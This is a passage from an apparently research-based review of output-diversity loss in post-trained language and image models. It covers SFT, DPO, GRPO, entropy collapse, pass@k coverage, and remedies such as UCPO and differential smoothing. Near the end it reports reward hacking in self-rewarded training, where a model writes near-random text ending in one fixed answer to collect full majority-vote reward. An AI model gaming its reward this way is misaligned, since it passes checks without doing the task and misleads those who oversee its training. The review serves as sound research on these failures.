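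*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up post, reports that text-davinci-003 did not have the preference for 97. Across several prompts, neither the base model nor the fine-tuned ones consistently had the highest entropy. Commenters objected that next-token entropy leaves out much of what people mean by sameness. A model can vary its wording and still end every story with a wedding party. One commenter found text-davinci-003 much worse than its predecessor at writing varied poetry.

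Comparing the two models is also a poor way to separate the effects of imitation and reinforcement, because fine-tuning on a model's most highly rated outputs is already a round of selection, much like the loop that Ferbach and colleagues studied. The 97 example is therefore evidence that a model's outputs can become less varied without a reinforcement-learning algorithm, but we can't tell from it whether the demonstrations or the selected outputs were responsible.

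### Which stage removes the most variety?

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a family of language models whose developers released the training data and the checkpoint from every stage. They compared 13 models of 7 billion parameters each on 15 tasks, with 16 answers per prompt.

The Think models reason before answering, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both are trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on ready-made preference pairs, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The RL-Zero models skip the first two stages. The table shows how much each stage changed the variety of meaning among responses to the same prompt, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

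| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Offline DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93 |

The Think models' supervised data came from only two teacher models, which probably explains their steep early loss of variety. The Instruct models' data came from more sources. Instruct training started from the Think model that had just finished supervised fine-tuning, and the new data restored about 40% of the variety that model had lost. DPO then removed more variety from the Instruct model than from the Think model, which had less left.

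Neither supervised fine-tuning on teachers' answers nor offline DPO trains a model on its own fresh outputs. Much of the loss of variety in Olmo 3 therefore happened without the loop that defines model collapse. But these results can't show whether online preference training is better or worse for variety than offline training, because the only online stage used verifiable rewards.

The answer also depends on whether researchers measure variety in wording or in meaning. On average, the effective number of different answers among the 16 fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, while the variety of wording stayed level or rose. In story writing, the Think model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, but its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A researcher who counted only distinct phrases would have concluded that its stories had become more diverse.

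Earlier studies disagree about which training stage makes outputs less varied. Karouzos and colleagues note that researchers have blamed DPO in storytelling, the reward step in other creative tasks and supervised fine-tuning in reasoning. One possible reason, according to *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, is that supervised and reward-based training affect the diversity of next-token predictions and of whole outputs differently.

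### Do raters prefer familiar text?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that annotators systematically favour familiar text, and that this "typicality bias" plays a central role in mode collapse. They report finding the bias in preference datasets.

A simple calculation shows how a mild bias could have a large effect. Suppose familiar text is text that the reference model finds probable, and that raters' taste for it adds $\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ to the reward. The best policy under the KL-penalised objective is then

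$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $r$ is the reward without the bias. Among equally good answers, this has the same effect as sampling whole answers at temperature $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, every probability is squared before rescaling. In the bird model, the sparrow's probability rises from 0.70 to 0.91, and the hoopoe's falls from 0.01 to about 0.0002, although nobody thinks the hoopoe is a worse answer.

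This explanation applies to both online and offline preference training, since both learn from the same kind of comparison. But it can't account for the Think model's loss of variety during supervised fine-tuning, where no rater compared answers. The calculation is also only approximate, because people may find a phrase familiar even though the model rarely produces it.

### A narrow target

Another possibility is that training works as intended and the objective's optimum is a narrow distribution. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue this in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, using the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, in which a reward gap of $\Delta$ multiplies the ratio between two answers' probabilities by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. Suppose the reference model assigns two answers equal probability and one earns 0.1 more reward. At $\beta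 = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues call a common setting, that answer is about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other at the optimum. At the 0.05 that Kirk and colleagues used, the ratio would be only about 7. The narrowness of the optimum therefore depends heavily on $\beta$ and on the scale of the rewards. Reward models rarely give two different answers exactly the same score, so this magnification affects nearly every pair of answers.

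*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same solution to prove that a KL penalty *prevents* mode collapse, because every answer the reference model can produce keeps a probability above zero. The mathematics in both papers is correct, but an answer with a probability of $10^{-43}$ will never appear in practice.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) write in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that naive reward maximisation without any penalty "unavoidably leads to distribution collapse". *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes this pressure to the goal of maximising expected reward, which the KL penalty opposes but does not remove. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that rare good outcomes get larger updates and the policy moves towards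 producing outcomes in proportion to their rewards.

When Kirk and colleagues raised the KL penalty, per-input diversity fell further, and so did performance. This doesn't fit the explanation above. If only the shape of the target mattered, a stronger penalty should keep the policy closer to the more varied supervised model.

### Does online sampling reinforce itself?

GX-Chen and colleagues' simplest experiment is also hard to explain by the target alone. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either "1" or "2", with a reward of 1 for either answer and 0 for anything else. Because the rewards are equal, the optimum keeps the two answers in their original ratio. Yet across a range of penalties and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving the same answer every time. In most of these runs the answer was "1", which was more likely at the start,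 and in the others it was apparently "2".

The objective doesn't favour "2", so chance must have put it ahead in those runs. Updates on fresh samples can then widen the lead, as in the earlier example with common, rare and wrong answers. This is the best evidence in these studies that the online loop itself removes variety, though the reward was a simple check rather than a human preference.

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy changes the rewards of good answers. It takes the good answer $z$ that the reference model finds most likely and gives every other good answer $y$ the reward

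$$r(z) + \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)},$$

which makes all good answers equally likely at the optimum. With this change, many runs produced "1" and "2" about equally often.

They also ran online preference training on a small chat model, with a reward model as the judge. Under GRPO, the score for variety of meaning fell about 12%, from 0.220 to 0.193. The number of distinct answers hardly changed (4.01 to 3.96), and wording became more varied. The remedy did not restore variety of meaning, but its best version raised the number of distinct answers to 4.62 and earned a higher reward from a separate judge.

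A 12% loss is smaller than the 23 points that offline DPO removed from the Instruct model, but the models, tasks and measures differ too much to rank the methods. A fair test would use the same starting model, prompts and judge for both methods. One policy would train on fresh pairs at every step, and the other on pairs drawn once from the starting model.

### Image generators

Preference training also makes image generators' outputs less varied, sometimes much less. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason, which is that the training target is narrow. If a single image has the highest reward, then as $\beta$ approaches zero, the best policy puts all its probability on that image, a distribution called a Dirac delta.

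The other reason is that the generator trains on its own samples, so kinds of image that become more common get more training signal. As with text, the KL penalty gives no direct signal to restore kinds of image that have disappeared from the samples.

Liu and colleagues tested two versions of Stable Diffusion with reward models that predict human preferences. Their own method, DRIFT, changes training in three ways:

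- It generates twice as many images as it needs for each prompt and trains on a cluster of similar ones.
- It adds random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt.
- It gives images a bonus for differing from others in their group.

The table shows results for PickScore, one of the reward models. Recall is roughly the share of the base model's range of images that a generator still covers.

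| Generator | Training | Reward | DreamSim diversity | Effective number of images | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Base model | 0.27 | 0.75 | 79.0 | 1.00 |
| | GRPO | 0.59 | 0.38 | 36.9 | 0.20 |
| | GRPO with KL penalty | 0.55 | 0.42 | 43.7 | 0.29 |
| | DRIFT | 0.92 | 0.57 | 44.9 | 0.30 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Base model | 0.17 | 0.65 | 72.7 | 1.00 |
| | GRPO | 0.74 | 0.38 | 36.2 | 0.07 |
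| | GRPO with KL penalty | 0.74 | 0.40 | 39.1 | 0.08 |
| | DRIFT | 0.91 | 0.47 | 44.0 | 0.17 |

DRIFT gives a better trade-off than GRPO, with higher rewards and somewhat more variety. But it restores much less variety than you would think from its DreamSim scores. DRIFT uses DreamSim during training, so those scores partly measure what it was optimising. On the older generator, it recovers about half of the DreamSim diversity lost under GRPO, but only 19% of the loss in the effective number of images and 12% of the loss in recall. Training on clusters of similar images may also discard unusual images that scored well. Liu and colleagues say that they aim to reduce diversity collapse and don't guarantee to eliminate it.

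### Does the loss deepen with more training?

In model collapse, damage builds up over generations even if nobody changes the settings. Liu and colleagues' plots show something similar for GRPO, where the range of generated images shrank steadily during training. But a policy moving towards a fixed, narrow target would also lose variety for a while and then stop. Telling the two apart would require training past the point where the reward levels off, with the same penalty and reference model, and checking whether variety keeps falling. Kirk and colleagues' main comparison used finished models, and Karouzos and colleagues compared the ends of stages, so neither study shows which is happening.

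In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn (2023) suspect that the update rule itself contributes to mode collapse. They propose a variant in which a fixed reward moves the policy only a fixed amount from where it started. When they tried it on neural networks, the policy did not collapse, but it was unclear whether training converged.

Resetting the reference model could turn a one-off loss of variety into a cumulative one. Suppose developers train to the optimum, make the resulting policy the new reference, and repeat. If raters' taste for familiar text stays the same, the exponent in the earlier formula grows by $\alpha/\beta$ each round. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ equal, the sparrow's probability reaches 0.91 after one round and over 0.99 after three. The loss would grow each round, much as it does in model collapse, but through selection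 instead of drift.

### Can temperature or prompts bring outputs back?

Raising the temperature often fails to make outputs more varied. *Mysteries of mode collapse* reports that a temperature of 1.4 made little difference to text-davinci-002's answers about bugs, while at 1.9 the output quickly became incoherent. *Generative AI mode collapse* describes the same problem more generally.

Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable whether or not they are sensible. Suppose a model gives its most likely token a probability of 99% and a sensible alternative 0.9%, while a thousand nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.1% equally. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.9 increases the sensible alternative's probability to only about 5%, but increases the combined probability of the nonsensical tokens to 39%.

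Changing the prompt can make outputs more varied. *Mysteries of mode collapse* reports that text-davinci-002 gave fairly evenly distributed random numbers when prompted to imitate a Python interpreter. Deliberately varied examples also helped when the task was to describe the shapes of letters. Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, which involves asking the model for several responses together with their probabilities, instead of asking for one response many times. It requires no further training.

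Not every change to the input works. Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without reasoning first, which lowered accuracy on hard tasks but generally did not restore variety. Their conclusion that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone" is too broad, because turning off reasoning is very different from asking for several answers. Liu and colleagues found that adding noise to image prompts during training helped, but adding it only afterwards had no noticeable effect.

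If a prompt can recover an output, the model can still produce it, and training has only changed the model's default behavior. The subtitle of *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) similarly distinguishes "default collapse" from the loss of "in-context steerability", meaning how well a prompt can move the model away from its defaults. Losing outputs that no prompt can recover would be closer to early collapse.

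Even when prompting recovers missing outputs, it may not restore the original distribution. A model asked for four different birds might list the hoopoe every time, although the hoopoe's original probability was 1%. The same prompts are also worth testing on recursively trained models, since they might recover some of those models' missing outputs.

### When users want less variety

People who ask a factual question usually want the right answer rather than a variety of answers, and some of the lost variety consists of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the loss remained when they looked only at correct answers. Less than 10% remained on HumanEval, a coding test, so nearly all the lost variety there came from removing errors. The share was 38% on another coding test, 57% to 64% on mathematics and 83% on a test of following precise instructions.

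Users may prefer the narrower model even for creative work. In story writing, a language-model judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models to the base model more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the base model's variety but won only about half of their comparisons. According to Karouzos and colleagues, *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that preference-tuned models have more diversity among their high-quality outputs.

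Someone who reads one good story can't see that the next thousand readers got much the same one. On PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested questions about values, the supervised stage of Think training removed 78% of the variety of meaning. Narrowing can also hurt accuracy. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers did worse than taking a single answer, because the models' most frequent answer was often the misconception. Asking a different model may not help much, since *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that aligned models from many families give similar answers to open-ended questions.

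## Does training on checkable answers lose rare solutions?

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers usually makes a model more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt. In several studies, however, the trained model solved slightly fewer problems than before when given hundreds or thousands of attempts at each, which suggests that some rare solutions had become rarer. Longer training produced the opposite result in at least one project, and rewards that favour unusual correct answers recover some of the loss.

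### How accuracy can rise while coverage falls

Suppose a model solves each of ten problems in 5% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@100 is over 99%, because a hundred attempts at a problem almost always include a success. After training, it solves six of the problems in 80% of attempts and the other four in one attempt out of 10,000. Pass@1 has risen to 48%, but pass@100 has fallen to about 60%. The trained model is therefore worse for someone who can run a hundred attempts and check them all, even though it is much better for someone who asks once.

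Training can lose rare solutions because it seldom reinforces them. If a policy solves a problem in 1% of attempts, about 92% of its groups of eight answers contain no correct answer, and GRPO learns nothing from those groups. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems keep changing the shared weights, which can make the rare solution even less likely.

### Base models and trained models at large k

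Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For mathematics, they mostly used published models that other researchers had trained with GRPO from Qwen2.5 models (7 to 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave both versions the same prompts, without worked examples, and drew up to 1,024 answers per problem.

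The trained models did better on single attempts, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in problems with diagrams.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it at several points. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

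| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

In the first 150 steps, the model gained 15 points of accuracy on new problems and lost less than one point of coverage. In the last 150, it gained 1.2 points of accuracy and lost 2.7 points of coverage, so stopping early would have kept most of the accuracy gain and avoided most of the coverage loss. When Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, with GRPO at step 150, coverage on new problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, against 69.1% for the base model.

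This is some of the best evidence that the loss builds up during training, as it does over the generations of a recursive loop. But it also looks like overfitting. With 128 prompts per step, the model would have seen each training problem about 29 times by step 450, and coverage fell nearly twice as far on new problems as on the training problems. The policy was also still improving on its training problems, so it may have been approaching a narrow end point instead of losing variety indefinitely.

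Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved at least once. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the trained model missed four that the base model solved and solved one that the base model missed. Two equally able models would also differ on a few hard problems by chance, but each would solve about as many that the other missed. The eight-to-one split across both sets would be unusual for such models, though the sample is small.

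They conclude that the base model can already produce all the reasoning that the trained model uses. Their direct evidence for this is limited to two problems, on which they measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's answers. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, did better than its base model at every k they tried. Those answers supplied outside information, whereas a pass-or-fail check supplies very little.

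### Is pass@k a fair measure?

One objection is that a model can guess the right answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. A model whose wrong reasoning is more varied could therefore seem able to solve more problems. Yue and colleagues removed 12 of the 30 AIME problems because the base model could sometimes guess them without reasoning, and the pattern remained. They also read the responses that reached the right answer on the hardest problems. In a set of school mathematics problems, the base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. Guessing is even less likely to explain the programming results, because an answer has to pass every test.

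Another problem is that the result depends on k, the number of attempts. With enough attempts, even random typing would produce a correct proof, so there is no sharp line between problems a model can and can't solve. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found a much later crossover than Yue and colleagues did. Its GRPO model was still 5 points ahead of the base model at k = 1,024, fell behind between 2,048 and 3,072, and was 3.8 points behind at 8,192.

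The sampling settings matter too. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and top-p sampling at 0.95. If the sampler applies the temperature first, as is usual, then in a choice between two tokens it never picks a token whose original probability is below about 15%. Training could therefore push a token from 20% to 10% and make a solution disappear from the samples, although the model would still produce it easily at a temperature of 1. To test this, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so the settings probably explain only part of the gap.

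But pass@k also misses the loss of one method when another still solves the problem, so a small drop in pass@k could accompany a much larger loss of methods.

### Why entropy falls

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured a policy's entropy, which is its uncertainty about the next token, averaged over its answers to training problems. They trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and code. In every run without a countermeasure, entropy dropped sharply and then kept falling towards zero, which they call entropy collapse. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps.

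They fitted the relation between performance $R$ and entropy $H$ with

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. When the entropy reaches zero, performance can rise no further than $b - a$. With $a = 20$ and $b = 60$, for example, accuracy would be 20% when $e^H = 2$ and could never exceed 40%. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted performance over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point. Cui and colleagues caution that the relation may not be universal, since other researchers have seen different patterns with other starting models or with data from outside the policy.

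Their explanation starts from a simple model in which each possible token has its own adjustable score. For a small step of size $\eta$, the change in entropy is approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log\pi(y),\; \pi(y)A(y)\big),$$

where $A(y)$ is the advantage of token $y$. Entropy falls when tokens that are already likely also receive high advantages. Suppose a policy gives one token a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, so its entropy is 0.72 bits. If the likely token earns more and its log-odds rise by 0.5, its probability becomes 0.87 and the entropy falls to 0.56 bits. If the rare token earns more and gains the same amount, the entropy rises to 0.87 bits.

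The first case is more common because a pretrained model's preferred token is usually a good choice. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout training and was higher on easy problems. It also varied widely across tokens. At the first step, the top 0.02% averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

Entropy can also change for reasons unrelated to which answers are good. PPO and GRPO often make several updates on the same batch of answers. They stop rewarding a token once its probability has grown by a set proportion, typically 20%, and they limit decreases in a similar way. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the upper limit reduces entropy and the lower one increases it, even when the rewards are random. The upper limit leaves common tokens more room to grow,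 since a token at 1% can rise only to about 1.2% on a batch, while one at 50% can rise to 60%. It therefore resembles a low sampling temperature in recursive training, which also consistently favours common outputs, with effects that add up.

### Is low entropy the problem?

Cui and colleagues proposed two remedies that act on a tiny share of tokens with very high covariance. Clip-Cov ignores some of these tokens during an update, and KL-Cov penalises changes to their probabilities. With KL-Cov, average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter model. These scores don't measure coverage, so they don't show whether rare solutions survived. Cui and colleagues also found no clear relationship between the entropy level they maintained and the model's performance.

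More recent work suggests entropy is an even less reliable guide. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several algorithms on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. One algorithm drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the larger model trained with it still solved 71% of the problems in MATH500, a standard set of competition problems. The algorithms ranked differently by entropy than by accuracy or pass@64. The practitioners' guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) also describes runs in which low entropy accompanied useful improvement, and advises reading entropy together with validation scores.

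Entropy falls partly because wrong answers disappear, as in the earlier example. Average uncertainty per token also doesn't show whether whole solutions have become more alike. Lochab and colleagues point out that a policy's wording can stay varied while its final solutions narrow to a few.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* also reports a failure that looks much more like late collapse. In a long run with Clip-Cov, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 60.8% of the MATH500 problems after 3,600 steps but only 0.2% after 4,000, and it did not recover. Its answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share that ended in a properly marked result fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. By then nearly every attempt failed, so most groups of answers had identical rewards and gave the algorithm nothing to learn from, which made recovery unlikely whatever started the decline. This was one run with one method,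 but it shows that a checkable reward doesn't guarantee stability.

### Prolonged training

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Yue and colleagues. After prolonged reinforcement learning, its models beat the base models across a wide range of k, including on problems where the base model failed however many attempts it had. The gains depended strongly on the length of training and the base model's competence at the task.

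Any test of "however many attempts" uses a finite number. If a model fails 256 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, so zero successes can't prove that a solution was absent. But a model that goes from no successes in hundreds of attempts to regular success has still improved in a way that matters. Yue and colleagues, who describe training as mere redistribution, would count this as making a rare solution common, but a policy that learns by sampling would acquire any new skill the same way.

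The two sets of results are compatible if training affects different problems differently. When a problem's only correct answer is rare, selection makes it more common as soon as the policy samples it. When a common correct answer already exists, a rare one becomes only slightly more common or even rarer, as in the earlier example with two correct answers and a wrong one. The range of tasks may also matter. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a second version of ProRL that combined still longer training with strong regularisation and tasks from many domains, whereas Yue and colleagues' own run repeated 2,000 mathematics problems.

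NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's gains from prolonged training stalled after thousands of steps, or even began to reverse. The paper proposes sampling more answers per prompt. A correct answer with a probability of 0.1% appears in 1.6% of groups of 16 answers but in 40% of groups of 512. Larger groups help a policy find rare answers, but they do less to keep a rare answer from losing probability to a common one with the same reward, because that happens even with unlimited samples.

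The strongest models of 2026 have solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, and developers train such models heavily with reinforcement learning. Models trained this way can therefore still find solutions that no person had written down. These successes are poor evidence about variety, though, because a theorem needs only one proof, and a laboratory can run a very large number of attempts and keep the one that passes a check. To find out whether rare solutions had disappeared, someone would have to give the same problems and the same number of attempts to the model from before reinforcement learning, and the leading developers rarely release those versions.

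### Rewarding unlikely correct answers

Gai and colleagues trace the loss of variety to two biases, one of which they call selection bias. In their mathematical setting, the developers draw one set of answers from the base model, give a reward of 1 to each correct answer in it, and solve the KL-penalised objective exactly. This treats a correct answer that isn't in the set like a wrong one, and rare answers are more likely to be left out. In a set of eight, an answer with a probability of 10% has a 57% chance of appearing, and one with a probability of 0.5% has a 4% chance.

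The other bias, reinforcement bias, is that a correct answer's probability grows in proportion to its starting value, which leaves the ratio between correct answers unchanged. If training doubles the probabilities of two correct answers, from 10% to 20% and from 0.5% to 1%, the first is still 20 times as likely as the second. In this setting, only selection bias reduces variety among the correct answers. Under ordinary policy gradients, feedback widens the ratio, but that feedback requires repeated sampling from the changing policy, which this setting leaves out.

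Their remedy, differential smoothing, changes the reward to

$$r_{\mathrm{DS}}(y) = \begin{cases} 1 - \gamma_p \log\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is correct,}\\ \gamma_n \log\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

Since the logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, a rare correct answer gets a bonus and a rare wrong one gets a penalty. At the optimum, the probabilities of the correct answers are proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)^{1-\gamma_p/\beta}$. The raters' taste for familiar text, described earlier, had the opposite effect and raised the exponent above 1. If $\gamma_p$ is half of $\beta$, a 100-to-1 ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers shrinks to 10 to 1. In practice, Gai and colleagues add the same kind of term to GRPO's advantages, using the probabilities of the policy that produced the answers.

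They tested this on Countdown, a game in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target, and on five mathematics benchmarks. In Countdown, the method improved pass@k by about 4% at every k. On the mathematics benchmarks, it raised pass@1 by 0.2 to 2.9 points and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points over ordinary GRPO. In the test with up to 8,192 attempts, the new model stayed ahead of its base model throughout, though its lead shrank from 12.7 points to 1.6.

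Gai and colleagues also offer a theorem that their reward beats a general entropy bonus in both accuracy and variety. The printed inequality for variety is reversed under their own definition. This is probably a slip, but the experiments support the method better than the theorem does.

### Spreading probability evenly over correct answers

The objective doesn't favor any particular split between common and rare correct answers, so Lochab and colleagues propose a specific target, the uniform-correct policy, which never gives a wrong answer and gives every correct one equally often. One argument for it is robustness. Suppose a prompt has four correct answers and something later makes one of them unusable. A uniform policy still succeeds 75% of the time whichever answer is lost, while the success rate of a policy that gave one answer 90% of the time could fall to 10%.

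Their method, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), maximises

$$\log Z - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u\,\|\,q),$$

where $Z$ is the total probability of correct answers, $q$ is the policy's distribution among them, $u$ is the uniform distribution over them, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty becomes infinite if the policy drops a correct answer completely, unlike the usual KL penalty, which barely registers such a loss.

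UCPO keeps GRPO's total advantage for correct answers but divides it differently. Suppose a group's five correct answers are four copies of an answer with probability 0.4 and one copy of an answer with probability 0.04. GRPO gives each of the five a fifth of the total. At $\tau = 0.2$, UCPO gives the rare one about 30% and each of the others about 17%. A correct answer that is missing from the group still gets nothing, so UCPO slows the loss of rare answers more directly than it restores lost ones.

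In the theory of collapse, each $y$ stands for a whole strategy, but the algorithm uses the probability of an exact text. The algorithm could therefore reward a new wording of the usual proof as well as a new proof.

Lochab and colleagues compared UCPO with several other remedies on three models and five mathematics benchmarks. One of those remedies, from *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), adds an entropy term to the advantage to encourage exploratory reasoning. The table gives average pass@1 and pass@64 in percent. The last column shows the average share of a correct answer's mathematical expressions that appear in none of the other correct answers to the same problem.

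| Method | DeepSeek-distilled 1.5B | DeepSeek-distilled 7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Variety of expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.8 / 74.8 | 47.4 / 79.7 | 34.1 / 68.4 | 0.182 |
| Entropy bonus | 41.6 / 75.0 | 48.0 / 81.7 | 31.4 / 69.0 | 0.154 |
| Entropy in the advantage | 40.1 / 75.5 | 46.4 / 83.1 | 32.1 / 72.4 | 0.181 |
| KL-Cov | 41.1 / 74.0 | 48.8 / 81.7 | 31.6 / 70.3 | 0.174 |
| Training for pass@k | 35.1 / 77.9 | 42.7 / 79.9 | 28.8 / 71.1 | 0.187 |
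| UCPO | 39.7 / 78.3 | 47.6 / 83.3 | 33.9 / 73.2 | 0.215 |

UCPO had the highest pass@64 for all three models, 3.5 to 4.8 points above GRPO. Its pass@1 was about two points lower on the smallest model and barely lower on the others. The largest gain on a single benchmark was 10 points or more on AIME 2024, where 10 points is only three problems. The comparison leaves out the models before training, so UCPO may have reduced a loss of coverage without eliminating it.

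### Entropy bonuses and KL penalties

An entropy bonus is the traditional way to keep a policy exploring, but it rewards variety among wrong answers as well as correct ones. Lochab and colleagues found that it raised pass@64 slightly but made the correct solutions less varied than under GRPO. It is also hard to tune. When Cui and colleagues tried it, coefficients of 0.001 and below had little effect, 0.01 made entropy explode, and 0.005 kept entropy stable but didn't outperform the other methods.

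Gai and colleagues found that the value of an entropy bonus depends on how many correct solutions a problem has. The bonus lowered pass@8 by 9% on logic puzzles with an average of 1.5 correct solutions, and by 6% on mathematics problems with 3.7. It raised pass@8 by 3.4% on Countdown problems with 15.7. This helps explain why some researchers recommend increasing entropy and others reducing it. Differential smoothing and UCPO avoid much of this conflict by separating correct answers from wrong ones.

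The ordinary KL penalty has worked surprisingly badly as a way to preserve variety. Cui and colleagues found that it kept entropy stable but lowered accuracy. With a small penalty (coefficient 0.001), Yue and colleagues got about the same pass@1 as without it but a much lower pass@128. In preference training, Kirk and colleagues found that a stronger penalty made summaries less varied. The objective's exact solution gives no reason to expect this, so the cause probably lies in how the algorithms approach it. Yue and colleagues did raise pass@128 by increasing the samples per prompt from 8 to 32, but they stopped that run early, and the trained model still fell behind its base model at large k.

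### Which definitions of collapse does the evidence meet?

Of the eight definitions of model collapse that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, the disappearance of tails fits these results best. Coverage at k = 256 fell as training continued, and the lost problems were ones that the base model rarely solved. But the tail is that of the base model's distribution, not the original human data, and "disappearance" means that solutions became too rare to find in a few hundred attempts.

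The evidence that variety falls towards zero is weaker than the phrase "entropy collapse" suggests. Uncertainty about the next token approaches zero in many runs, but much of that fall comes from models making fewer mistakes, and the trained models in Yue and colleagues' study still solved nearly as many problems as their base models. We mostly don't know whether whole clusters of methods vanish, because pass@k doesn't distinguish one method from another and a count of new expressions is only a rough substitute. The Clip-Cov run that ended in overlong, unfinished answers meets the definition of collapse based on outputs that the real data don't support, but a new proof might meet it too, so that definition is of little use here.

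This evidence does not establish that the loop itself reduced coverage. Yue and colleagues did not train a comparison model on answers drawn once from the base model, the control described earlier, so selection or overfitting could be enough to explain the reduction.

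## What happens when the model's own outputs also shape the reward?

Training a model on rewards it generates itself usually raises its accuracy at first, sometimes as much as training on correct answers does. In long runs on large datasets, the model then tends to find outputs that score highly without being right, and its accuracy falls. The variety of its outputs often falls too, but either decline can occur without the other.

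Reinforcement learning comes closest to plain recursive training when the model judges its own outputs. A test suite or a human rater adds outside information with every verdict, but a model that judges itself has only the prompts and its own samples to work with in each round. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless calls it an open question how far earlier findings about model collapse apply here, because reinforcement learning doesn't simply imitate the samples. Pipelines that keep retraining a reward model on the policy's outputs fall in between, because people still supply the labels but the policy determines which outputs get labelled.

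### Rewarding the majority answer

Shafayat and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each problem. They used the most frequent final answer as the label and gave every solution that reached it a reward of 1. They trained on three sets of mathematics problems and tested the models on other competition problems.

Peak accuracy was about double the starting model's on all three training sets, and on two of them it matched training with true answers. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while a model trained on the true answers kept slowly improving. Training on the easier MATH problems for more than two passes also ended in collapse.

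After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This earned the full reward because all 32 solutions agreed. Token entropy would not reveal this failure, because the text before the answer was highly varied.

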